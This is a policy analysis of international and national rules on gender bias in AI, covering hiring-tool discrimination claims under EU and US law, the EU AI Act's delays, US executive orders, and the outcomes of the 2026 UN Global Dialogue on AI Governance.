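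Chile has one of the more substantial policies. Its 2024 update provides for bias and non-discrimination assessments throughout the AI lifecycle, which is close to what UN Women asked for two years later. It also requires training data and research to draw on a diverse range of social groups, supports the advancement of women in AI, and notes that automation could widen existing gaps. Government officials can turn these provisions into tasks, such as a test before release, but a woman in Chile could not sue a company for ignoring them because the policy is not a statute.

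Gender mainstreaming has been official policy in Sweden for decades, yet the country's AI and digital policy documents of the early 2020s contained few traces of it. A general commitment to mainstreaming evidently does not ensure that policies on new subjects will address gender. Somebody has to write the gender provisions, and a technology ministry may assume that this is another ministry's job.

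APC, an international network that campaigns for digital rights, found that references to fairness or inclusion in AI frameworks often came without audits, indicators or safeguards. It also found that most AI frameworks neglect online abuse of women, and that the rules on such abuse leave out AI. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, 164 of 215 recent AI-related frameworks (76 per cent) are non-binding.

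### Binding and non-binding texts

The main international texts differ in legal force and in how directly they address gender. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) sees a shift towards explicit provisions on gender, but finds the treatment of gender inconsistent across documents.

| Text | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| CEDAW, the UN women's rights convention (1979) | Binding on 189 states | Action against discrimination "by any person, organization or enterprise" |
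| EU directive on equal treatment of women and men (2006) | Binding through national law | No sex discrimination in "selection criteria and recruitment conditions" |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding, in stages | Checks for bias likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law" |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | AI activities that "respect equality, including gender equality" |
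| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | Non-binding | Women's rights "not violated at any stage of the AI system life cycle" |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI (March 2024) | Non-binding | Respect for human rights "throughout the life cycle of artificial intelligence systems" |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Non-binding | Cooperation that will "mainstream a gender perspective" |
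| WSIS+20 outcome (December 2025) | Non-binding | Closing the digital gap between women and men |

CEDAW predates modern AI by decades but covers much of UN Women's call. Governments that have ratified it must act against discrimination by private companies, including those that make or use AI. They must also work against prejudices based on "stereotyped roles for men and women". Discrimination law does little to help a woman who objects that an image generator draws every engineer as a man, because nobody has refused her anything, but CEDAW gives her government a duty to address such stereotypes. But the duty is vague, and the expert committee that reviews governments' reports cannot fine anyone. The United States signed the convention in 1980 but has never ratified it.

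The EU AI Act sets much more precise duties, but the most relevant ones do not apply yet. It classes AI tools for targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to examine training data for possible bias, document how accurate the tools are for particular groups, and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to tell applicants when they use such tools to make or help make decisions about them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

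These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for recruitment tools to 2 December 2027. The Act's bans, including one on most systems that infer workers' emotions, have applied since February 2025, and its first rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Neither the bans nor the rules for general-purpose models require an employer to check a CV tool for gender bias.

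The Act's preamble mentions gender equality, and Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct that assess harm to it, but the binding articles refer to discrimination in general. That wording still covers sex discrimination, which is already unlawful in the EU, so a developer that ignores gender cannot meet the duty to check for unlawful discrimination. A bigger weakness is that the Act sets no measure of fairness and no limit on the gap between women and men. As in the earlier hiring example, one tool can pass a test of true-positive rates and fail a test of selection rates.

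The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, to come into force. The convention's duty on gender equality is the most explicit in any AI treaty, but it applies fully only to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures".

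### What governments promised without binding themselves

UNESCO's recommendation is the closest of these texts to UN Women's call and the most detailed on gender. Its section on gender equality asks governments to set aside public money for gender-responsive schemes, include a gender action plan in their digital policies and consider gender in ethical impact assessments. UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation unanimously in 2021, so nearly every government had agreed to the substance of the 2026 call five years earlier. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and has given notice that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

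The General Assembly's March 2024 resolution is broader in scope and weaker on gender. It calls on states to avoid AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and it includes gender equality among the wider goals AI should serve. The United States drafted it under President Biden, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

The Global Digital Compact gave UN Women about half of what Molinier's position paper had asked for. Governments made gender equality one of the Compact's principles, but not the separate goal Molinier had proposed. They also promised to counter violence that technology enables or amplifies.

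UN Women tried again the following year with *A Digital Revolution* (2025), a brief for governments that described the twentieth anniversary of the World Summit on the Information Society as an opportunity to add a stand-alone gender objective. The anniversary review, WSIS+20, ended in December 2025 with a text that supports gender equality but keeps the summit's eleven existing lines of action, none of which is devoted to gender. The brief is part of a voluntary programme in which each government picks one or two priorities, so a government could take part without choosing AI or technology.

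Non-binding texts can still influence policy. In the 2024 index, Adams and colleagues found that UNESCO's work was the main way countries were building their capacity for responsible AI, and many cited its recommendation as the basis for their work. A ministry that wants to require bias tests can use the recommendation to show that its government has already agreed, though ignoring it has no legal consequence.

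### If an AI tool rejects a woman's job application

Suppose a woman applies for a job, an AI tool ranks her CV below the cut-off, and no recruiter reads it. She suspects the tool favours men.

In the Netherlands, she could bring a claim under Dutch equal treatment law, which puts the EU directive into effect. That law bans direct discrimination, such as marking a CV down because it is a woman's, and indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts women at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. She doesn't have to prove anyone meant to discriminate. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

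Those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a software engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. The court held that she had no right to see who had got the job, but that an employer's refusal to give any information could count as evidence. Data protection law also lets someone who is subject to a fully automated decision ask for an explanation. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the court ruled that the company must explain the procedure it actually applied in terms the person can understand. This right may apply even when a recruiter makes the final decision, because the court ruled in 2023 that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the person who receives it relies on it heavily.

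She could sue for damages, or first go to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which is free but gives only non-binding rulings. In 2022 the Institute found that Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, had enough evidence to suspect that her university's exam software discriminated by race, because it had repeatedly failed to detect her face. This shifted the burden of proof to the university and led to an examination of the software. Pocornie did not win, because in 2023 the Institute accepted the university's evidence from the software's records.

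The Institute's 2025 ruling on Facebook is closer to this woman's situation. The Institute found that the company's algorithm discriminated by sex in choosing who saw job adverts. Campaigners had shown that adverts for receptionists went overwhelmingly to women and those for mechanics to men. It makes sense that an organisation brought the complaint, because a woman who never sees an advert doesn't know what she has missed.

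In the United States, her main claim would be under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers with at least 15 staff. She could claim disparate treatment if the employer intended to treat women worse, or disparate impact, which doesn't require intent, if a neutral-looking tool rejected women much more often than men. The tool in the earlier hiring example would suggest disparate impact because its selection ratio of 0.69 is below the four-fifths guideline. The employer would then have to show that the tool was job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, she could win by showing that the employer had refused to adopt an equally good method that discriminated less.

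She would first have to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, within 180 days, or 300 in states with their own agency. The EEOC is now unlikely to help with a disparate-impact claim. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. The law has not changed, so she can still sue. But she has only her own rejection letter, while the employer and its supplier hold the results for the other applicants. The EEOC could have demanded those results. Without the agency's help, she needs a lawyer willing to take the case far enough for a court to order their release.

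She may also be able to sue the supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its software had screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, and in 2025 let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The case is not about sex, but the reasoning would apply to a woman rejected by the same kind of tool.

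A job applicant's rights also depend on where she lives. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use it. New York City requires an independent bias audit of many hiring tools each year, with published selection rates for women and men. If the rate for women were less than 80% of the rate for men, she would have statistics that applicants elsewhere struggle to get. However, the city law does not require employers to stop using a tool with a bad result.

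The Dutch claim looks easier to start, but the American one could be larger if many applicants join it. If the American claim rests only on disparate impact, the court can award back pay or order the employer to hire her, but it cannot award punitive damages. A man has the same rights as she does in both countries. This matters in practice because most tests of recent models find that they favor women. In 2025, the US Supreme Court confirmed that members of a majority group do not need stronger evidence than anyone else.

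American law also limits how an employer may correct a tool. Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting employment test results by sex or using different pass marks for women and men. An employer that finds a gap between women and men would be safer changing the inputs or the method for everyone than adding points to women's scores.

### The US order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that covers only large language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's examples of DEI include manipulating how the sexes are represented and concepts such as unconscious bias and intersectionality. A supplier that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's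 removal.

The order's rationale is that officials need accurate answers and that developers have sacrificed accuracy to appear inclusive. It cites a model, apparently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. Google admitted that mistake, so the concern has a factual basis. Anyone who asks developers to correct bias should also ask them to test for overcorrection, which UN Women does not do in its call.

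But an uncorrected model can be inaccurate. Guilbeault and colleagues found that language models portray women as younger than men in the same jobs, although census data show no such difference. Correcting that would make a model's output more truthful. The order also opposes sex discrimination, and it does not prohibit comparing error rates for women and men. A developer could follow most of the testing advice in UN Women's older papers and still sell to the US government. The greater risk is that companies drop this work anyway, because the order lists "unconscious bias" among the ideas it condemns and a cautious supplier may not want to explain how the work differs from that idea.

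A second order, from December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. It singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that, according to the order, might "force AI models to produce false results". This concern is serious, because forcing equal selection rates can make a tool less accurate, as the earlier hiring example showed. But disparate-impact law does not require equal rates, and it lets an employer keep a tool that measures who can do the job.

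### US opposition to global rules and to UN Women

The Trump administration also objects to AI regulation in general, and to the UN's role in making it. Vice President JD Vance argued in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to Bloomberg, Trump has since told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

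Part of this objection is a reasonable worry about cost. A company with ten employees and one AI product cannot run the same tests as Google, and rules written in 2024 may be a poor fit for the systems of 2027. The EU conceded some of this by delaying the AI Act. However, the administration does not object to every government condition on what a model produces, since its order on "woke AI" imposes one. That order uses the government's purchasing power, which is also the easiest method for a government that agrees with UN Women but does not want to pass a new law.

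In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including UN Women and UNFPA. UN Women has no members in the ordinary sense, so leaving means not funding it or taking part in its work. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's complaints about such organisations included campaigns for gender equity. Five months later, UN Women appealed to the people who make decisions about AI. Many of them work for American companies, and UN Women had no prospect of support from the US government. Those companies still have to obey the law in the EU and other markets, which probably gives them a stronger reason to test for bias than anything UN Women can offer.

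### Disputes over the word "gender"

Governments have argued about the word "gender" at the UN for more than thirty years. At the 1995 conference in Beijing, some delegations feared that it would include identities other than male and female. The conference settled the matter by stating that the word had its ordinary, generally accepted meaning, without defining it.

The argument over the word "gender" reached AI policy in 2020, when EU governments were drafting joint conclusions on AI and fundamental rights. Poland refused to support the phrase "gender equality" because the EU treaties refer to equality between women and men. The other 26 governments backed the text, but Germany, which chaired the talks, had to publish it in its own name instead of the Council's. In January 2025 Trump ordered US agencies to replace "gender" with "sex" in their policies and documents, and American diplomats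 have since opposed the word "gender" at the UN.

C-Fam, the Washington group that opposed UN Women's call, also argues that UN bodies use AI to promote "gender ideology" that member states never agreed to. Its *AI Factsheet* (2025) cites, for example, a UN tool that analyses radio discussions in Uganda for attitudes to reproductive health and violence against women. C-Fam also objects to a UN advisory body's recommendation on quickly removing deceptive content, which could restrict lawful speech if officials decide what is deceptive.

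C-Fam is right that governments have never agreed on a definition of "gender", and a UN agency that relies on the ambiguity invites this complaint. But governments did agree to UNESCO's section on gender, and 189 of them are bound by CEDAW, which refers to women and men. Most of UN Women's call would still apply if it used a different word. An agency can compare a hiring tool's results for women and men, or remove a fake nude of a schoolgirl, without settling what "gender" means. The dispute does affect whether a developer should also report results for transgender people, and governments will probably continue to differ on that.

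## What happened after the call?

UN Women's call seems to have had little effect on the Global Dialogue two weeks later. The co-chairs' list of points on which participants were starting to agree mentions children but not women. Civil society groups asked for much more than UN Women had, including compulsory gender impact assessments. In September UN Women launched a hub for its own work on AI.

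### How the Dialogue worked

The President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors as co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They did not have to get governments to agree on a text. Instead they wrote a summary of the discussions, which leaves a chair some freedom over what to include. The United Nations sorted the subjects in the Assembly's resolution into four themes:

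- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- gaps between countries in skills, access and computing power
- safe and trustworthy AI, and how well different countries' rules fit together
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

None of these mentions women or gender. Delegates could raise gender under any of them, which is how gender mainstreaming should work, but they didn't have to.

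The environment was missing from the list too. United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, a transcript of the session on the first theme, records the chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which co-hosted the session, pointing out the omission and asking for the environment to be on the next Dialogue's agenda. Minutes later a co-chair, Rasheed Khan of the software company Yellow.ai, listed the environment as one of five "lenses" for the afternoon. Nobody did the same for women in the opening remarks.

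Reports of the attendance differ. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 member states registered, according to *The design of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Graduate Institute's Gender Centre. The United Nations officially counted over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. If both figures are right, up to about a quarter of those who registered did not take part. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, put attendance at around 4,000. None of these figures separates women from men.

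### What speakers said about women

At the opening session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for any future agreement on AI to put safety first, especially for children. According to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock then urged collective action against the "sinister" side of AI and said that a reported 99 per cent of deepfakes are sexual and 96 per cent target women and girls. These figures look like older counts of pornographic deepfakes with the two percentages swapped.

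Notes from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), a network of religious organisations, record another statistic from the second day, that 90 per cent of gender-based misinformation targeted women and girls. Most people would expect such misinformation to target women, and the figure does not show how much of it there is or how far AI is responsible. The statistic appears in a passage on children's online safety, next to UNICEF's finding that children take up AI three times faster than adults.

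The EU gave a clearer statement of government support at the Human Rights Council on 24 June, two days after UN Women's call. It said that it shared a UN working group's call for "gender-responsive and human rights-based AI governance", as the European Union's *HRC62* (2026) records. Endorsing this principle did not require the EU to change any law. But its language was almost the same as UN Women's, so the idea had support among governments that also took part in AI policy.

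Most of the detailed discussion of women took place at side events. Five organisations, including Women at the Table and Women in AI, ran a 45-minute lunchtime session on gender-responsive governance on 7 July, announced in Globethics' *Gendering AI* (2026). EQUALS, a partnership that promotes women in technology, held two discussions at the AI for Good summit, one about trade and digital business. Speakers there agreed that women needed skills and chances to lead as well as access to technology. In a written statement, WACC's *Women's Human Rights, Gender Equality and AI*, three media and gender networks urged both the Dialogue and the summit to commit to "an AI for women and girls".

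The Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum, a yearly UN meeting on digital development, shared a conference centre and competed for the same audience. In *Safe and Inclusive AI Governance*, Gómez Herazo (2026) reported on sessions of the Dialogue and the WSIS Forum that she attended on 6 July for Soroptimist International, a women's organisation. A group with only one or two delegates had to choose between speaking to ministers and meeting its allies.

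### The scientific panel and the co-chairs' summary

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN set up to assess the evidence, released its preliminary report on 1 July to give governments a common set of facts before they met. The announcement lists seven areas that the report covers, including economic implications, security, and "human rights, information & democracy" (United Nations, 2026). Another of the seven headings mentions child safety, but none mentions gender. Discrimination against women could come under human rights or the economy, so the headings alone do not show how much attention the panel gave it.

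One comment in the announcement is close to UN Women's argument. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned that AI could widen inequality and leave communities dependent on "systems built without them in mind". He was referring to places without strong institutions, skills or data, and did not mention women. Most of the other quotations are about the speed of AI progress and the risk of catastrophic harm.

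The panel's work could still help women who have suffered deepfake abuse. Civil society groups cited the panel's doubts about whether existing liability laws can hold multinational companies responsible for harm from their AI products. A woman faces this problem if someone anonymous uses an AI tool to alter her picture and the company that makes the tool denies responsibility.

The co-chairs' summary came out after the Dialogue. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

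- AI could do a lot for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills require investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, "and in particular protecting children from AI-related harms", need attention throughout the AI life cycle.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The third area is close to UN Women's demand because it covers the whole lifecycle, but it singles out children, whereas UN Women had asked for a focus on women and girls. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives a similar account of the summary's recurring themes, including human rights and children. A government could cite the third area in support of a bias test, since human rights include women's rights, but it would have to make that connection itself.

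The list covers only points of convergence, so it could omit a subject that came up often in the discussions. This may be why it mentions children but not women. Hardly any government objects to protecting children, but several dispute the word "gender", which gives co-chairs looking for common ground a reason to avoid it. They could have written "women and girls" instead, as the General Assembly often does.

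### What civil society groups asked for

The Gender in Digital Coalition, an alliance of feminist and digital rights groups, had sent its demands to the organisers in May. The submission from the Gender in Digital Coalition (2025) has the date 7 May 2025, evidently a slip for 2026, because it mentions an AI summit that India held in February 2026. After the Dialogue, the coalition's civil society members joined four other coalitions in writing Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which told the co-chairs what their summary ought to contain. Both documents are much more specific than UN Women's call:

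| | UN Women, June 2026 | Gender in Digital Coalition, May 2026 | Joint read-out, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | Gender equality at every stage, but no particular check | Mandatory gender impact assessments, within binding rules on due diligence | Mandatory gender impact assessments, and minimum results for each group in high-stakes uses |
| Bans | None named | Red lines for deepfakes and AI-made abuse, and a halt to systems that violate human rights | Red lines for uses that violate rights |
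| Role of affected women | Their knowledge should inform AI | Speaking rights in plenaries and seats on an advisory group | Direct funding so that they can take part in oversight |

The biggest difference is the word "mandatory". The Gender in Digital Coalition argues that voluntary commitments by companies and states have failed to protect women, and that governments in the Global South use AI in public services without having to assess its effects on women first. Requiring this assessment before release would put the burden on the organisation that wants to use the system, rather than on a woman who has to complain after being harmed.

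UN Women had asked for nearly all of this in Molinier's 2024 position paper, so the coalitions were defending a position that UN Women had since softened. UN Women relies on government funding and corporate partners, which may explain the change. The softer wording gave governments no definite proposal to adopt or refuse.

The coalitions' version also has gaps. Neither document specifies which systems would need an assessment, who would carry it out or what result would stop a release, so an employer could meet the duty by filling in a form. A small council might need the same paperwork for a chatbot that gives out library opening hours as for a system that screens welfare claims.

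The joint read-out partly addresses this: it calls for "mandatory demographic performance thresholds" in medicine, the courts and social protection. A threshold is a minimum result that a system must reach for every group. Suppose a health ministry allows a diagnostic tool only if it misses no more than 10 per cent of cases. A tool that misses 6 per cent of cases in men and 14 per cent in women would pass on average if both groups had the same number of cases, but it would fail if the limit applied to each group. This is stricter than the EU AI Act, which sets no such limit. The read-out leaves open which measure to use and what the minimum should be.

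The proposals on bans are harder to judge. The read-out calls for a "precautionary approach" as the starting point for all AI, and the Gender in Digital Coalition wants a halt to systems that pose significant risks to human rights until safeguards are in place. Such caution makes sense for a nudification app, which has almost no legitimate use. It is less convincing for a tool that reads X-rays in a clinic without a radiologist, where women also lose out if the tool arrives two years late. The read-out's examples of uses that governments should prohibit or suspend include biometric mass surveillance and social scoring but not sexual deepfakes, although it elsewhere calls for "zero tolerance" of such images.

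The Gender in Digital Coalition wants governments to monitor AI-related abuse of women across borders, because a victim often has no recourse when the abuser lives in another country. But it warns that states could use the same monitoring to repress activists and journalists, including women, so it also asks for independent oversight by civil society.

Both documents also describe harm that UN Women's call leaves out. The joint read-out says that 2.2 billion people, disproportionately women, are still offline and largely missing from AI training data. These gaps could become permanent as developers increasingly train new models on the output of old ones. The Gender in Digital Coalition describes the low pay of women who label data, moderate content or assemble electronics. Testing a system's output would not reveal this harm, because a system could treat its users equally and still depend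 on badly paid women to build it.

### Does counting women help them?

The Geneva Graduate Institute's commentary criticises how the UN discusses gender as well as how often. It argues that gender reached the main stage mostly "once it had been reduced to statistics", and gives Baerbock's deepfake figures as the example. Ministers heard these figures without the discussion at a side event on gendering AI, where panellists noted that the audience was mostly women who already agreed with them.

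The commentary connects this to a longer dispute about gender mainstreaming. Feminist scholars of international relations have found that mainstreaming sometimes helps women but sometimes reduces equality to counting the women in the room or the money in a budget. Jacqui True gives the example of a project in Bangladesh that lent mobile phones to poor women so that they could reach the market. The organisers could report the number of phones, but the causes of the women's poverty remained. An AI company that raised its share of women by hiring more of them as data annotators would be doing much the same.

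This is a serious criticism of UN Women's approach, because UN Women opened its call with two percentages and repeated several others without their sources. From a figure such as "44 per cent of AI systems", a minister can learn that there is a problem, but not whether the remedy is better data, a different goal or a ban. Baerbock's figures have the same fault, since a government that wanted to act on them would need to know who makes the deepfakes, with which tools, and why platforms leave them online.

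There is still a good case for reporting numbers, and the Gender in Digital Coalition makes part of it. It wants gender equality to be "a named, tracked, and reported outcome" of the Dialogue, because a theme meant to run through everything easily disappears. The four themes and the co-chairs' list support this. If the organisers had promised to report how many recommendations dealt with women, having none would at least have embarrassed them.

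People can also use numbers to find harm that nobody would notice in conversation. Welfare applicants in Amsterdam knew only their own results, and the city discovered Smart Check's bias against women only by comparing groups.

The commentary's objection is therefore stronger against statistics in a speech than against test results that somebody has to act on. Its author objects mainly to "bare statistics" without context, and also calls for AI evaluations that are independent of developers, which would produce many more numbers. A regulator would need a threshold to enforce and some understanding of why a system failed to meet it.

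At one plenary, the organisers left post-it notes on chairs and collected comments at the exit. For the next Dialogue, the commentary suggests collecting comments digitally, analysing them with AI and showing the results during the session so that speakers can respond. It also recommends "transversal politics", a method from women's peace groups in which people with very different identities and views start from what they have in common. For gender and AI, that would mean inviting governments that dislike the word "gender" to discuss, for example, fake nudes of schoolgirls, an issue on which they might well agree with feminist groups. This would be more useful than another panel for supporters. However, the commentary gives no example of such a format changing a rule on AI, and ministers on a two-day visit may not stay for it.

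Even if the Dialogue improved, governments would still make decisions about AI elsewhere. The commentary lists rival forums, including the US-led Pax Silica initiative, the G7's Hiroshima process and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in Shanghai about ten days after the Geneva meeting. The Dialogue included more countries than any of these forums but had no power over them. It also left military AI and domestic surveillance off its agenda, although both can affect women.

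### UN Women's hub

AI was again a major subject when the General Assembly met in New York in September. In *Strategic Blindness at UNGA 81*, an opinion piece for the news agency IPS, Mohamed (2026) noted that Guterres's opening speech covered both killer robots and the loss of women's rights. Mohamed argued that governments responded very differently to the two warnings, and that the opening speeches focused heavily on technology. President Macron of France, for example, warned that a few powers could decide the planet's future.

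UN Women made much the same complaint when it launched its Digital, Innovation and AI Hub. According to Down To Earth's 28 September report on the launch, UN Women said that women and girls were largely absent from the Assembly's debates on technology. The hub is to bring together governments, technology companies, researchers, AI experts and women's rights organisations. Its tasks include countering online violence and gender bias in AI, and building gender-responsive policies into new technologies.

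The hub is a more practical step than the June call because it gives a ministry or company somewhere to go for help. But it gives UN Women no new powers, and it started at a bad time for raising money, with the United States withdrawing from UN Women and the merger with UNFPA still in dispute.

The hub would be most useful if it produced things governments cannot easily make themselves. It could publish a standard gender impact assessment for AI, with worked examples, or test widely used models on tasks such as summarising care records and publish separate results for women and men. Small countries and city councils could then use these assessments and results without paying for their own. If the hub mainly holds events and reports how many women attended, it will repeat the problem the Geneva commentary describes.

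### The next Dialogue

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. By November 2026 it had new co-chairs, who were planning the following months. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggested that the co-chairs use the scientific panel's work to guide their consultations and the structure of the meeting. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027. If the co-chairs follow this advice, the panel's choice of subjects will matter more than it did in Geneva, and supporters of UN Women's call would do well to send the panel evidence on gender bias early.

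The Gender in Digital Coalition had asked for a formal way for civil society to give the panel feedback, so that the panel's assessments would reflect what feminist groups and people in the Global South know. It also wanted later Dialogues to take place outside the Global North. New York does not meet that request, and visa problems may keep some people away, as they did in Geneva. The joint read-out asks the organisers to help participants get visas and to tell speakers at least two weeks ahead if a panel's format changes.

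The environment may have a better chance than gender of being named on the 2027 agenda. UNEP asked for this on stage in Geneva, and the five coalitions called it a priority for the second Dialogue. In their read-out, the coalitions made several demands on gender but did not ask for it to be a theme of its own.
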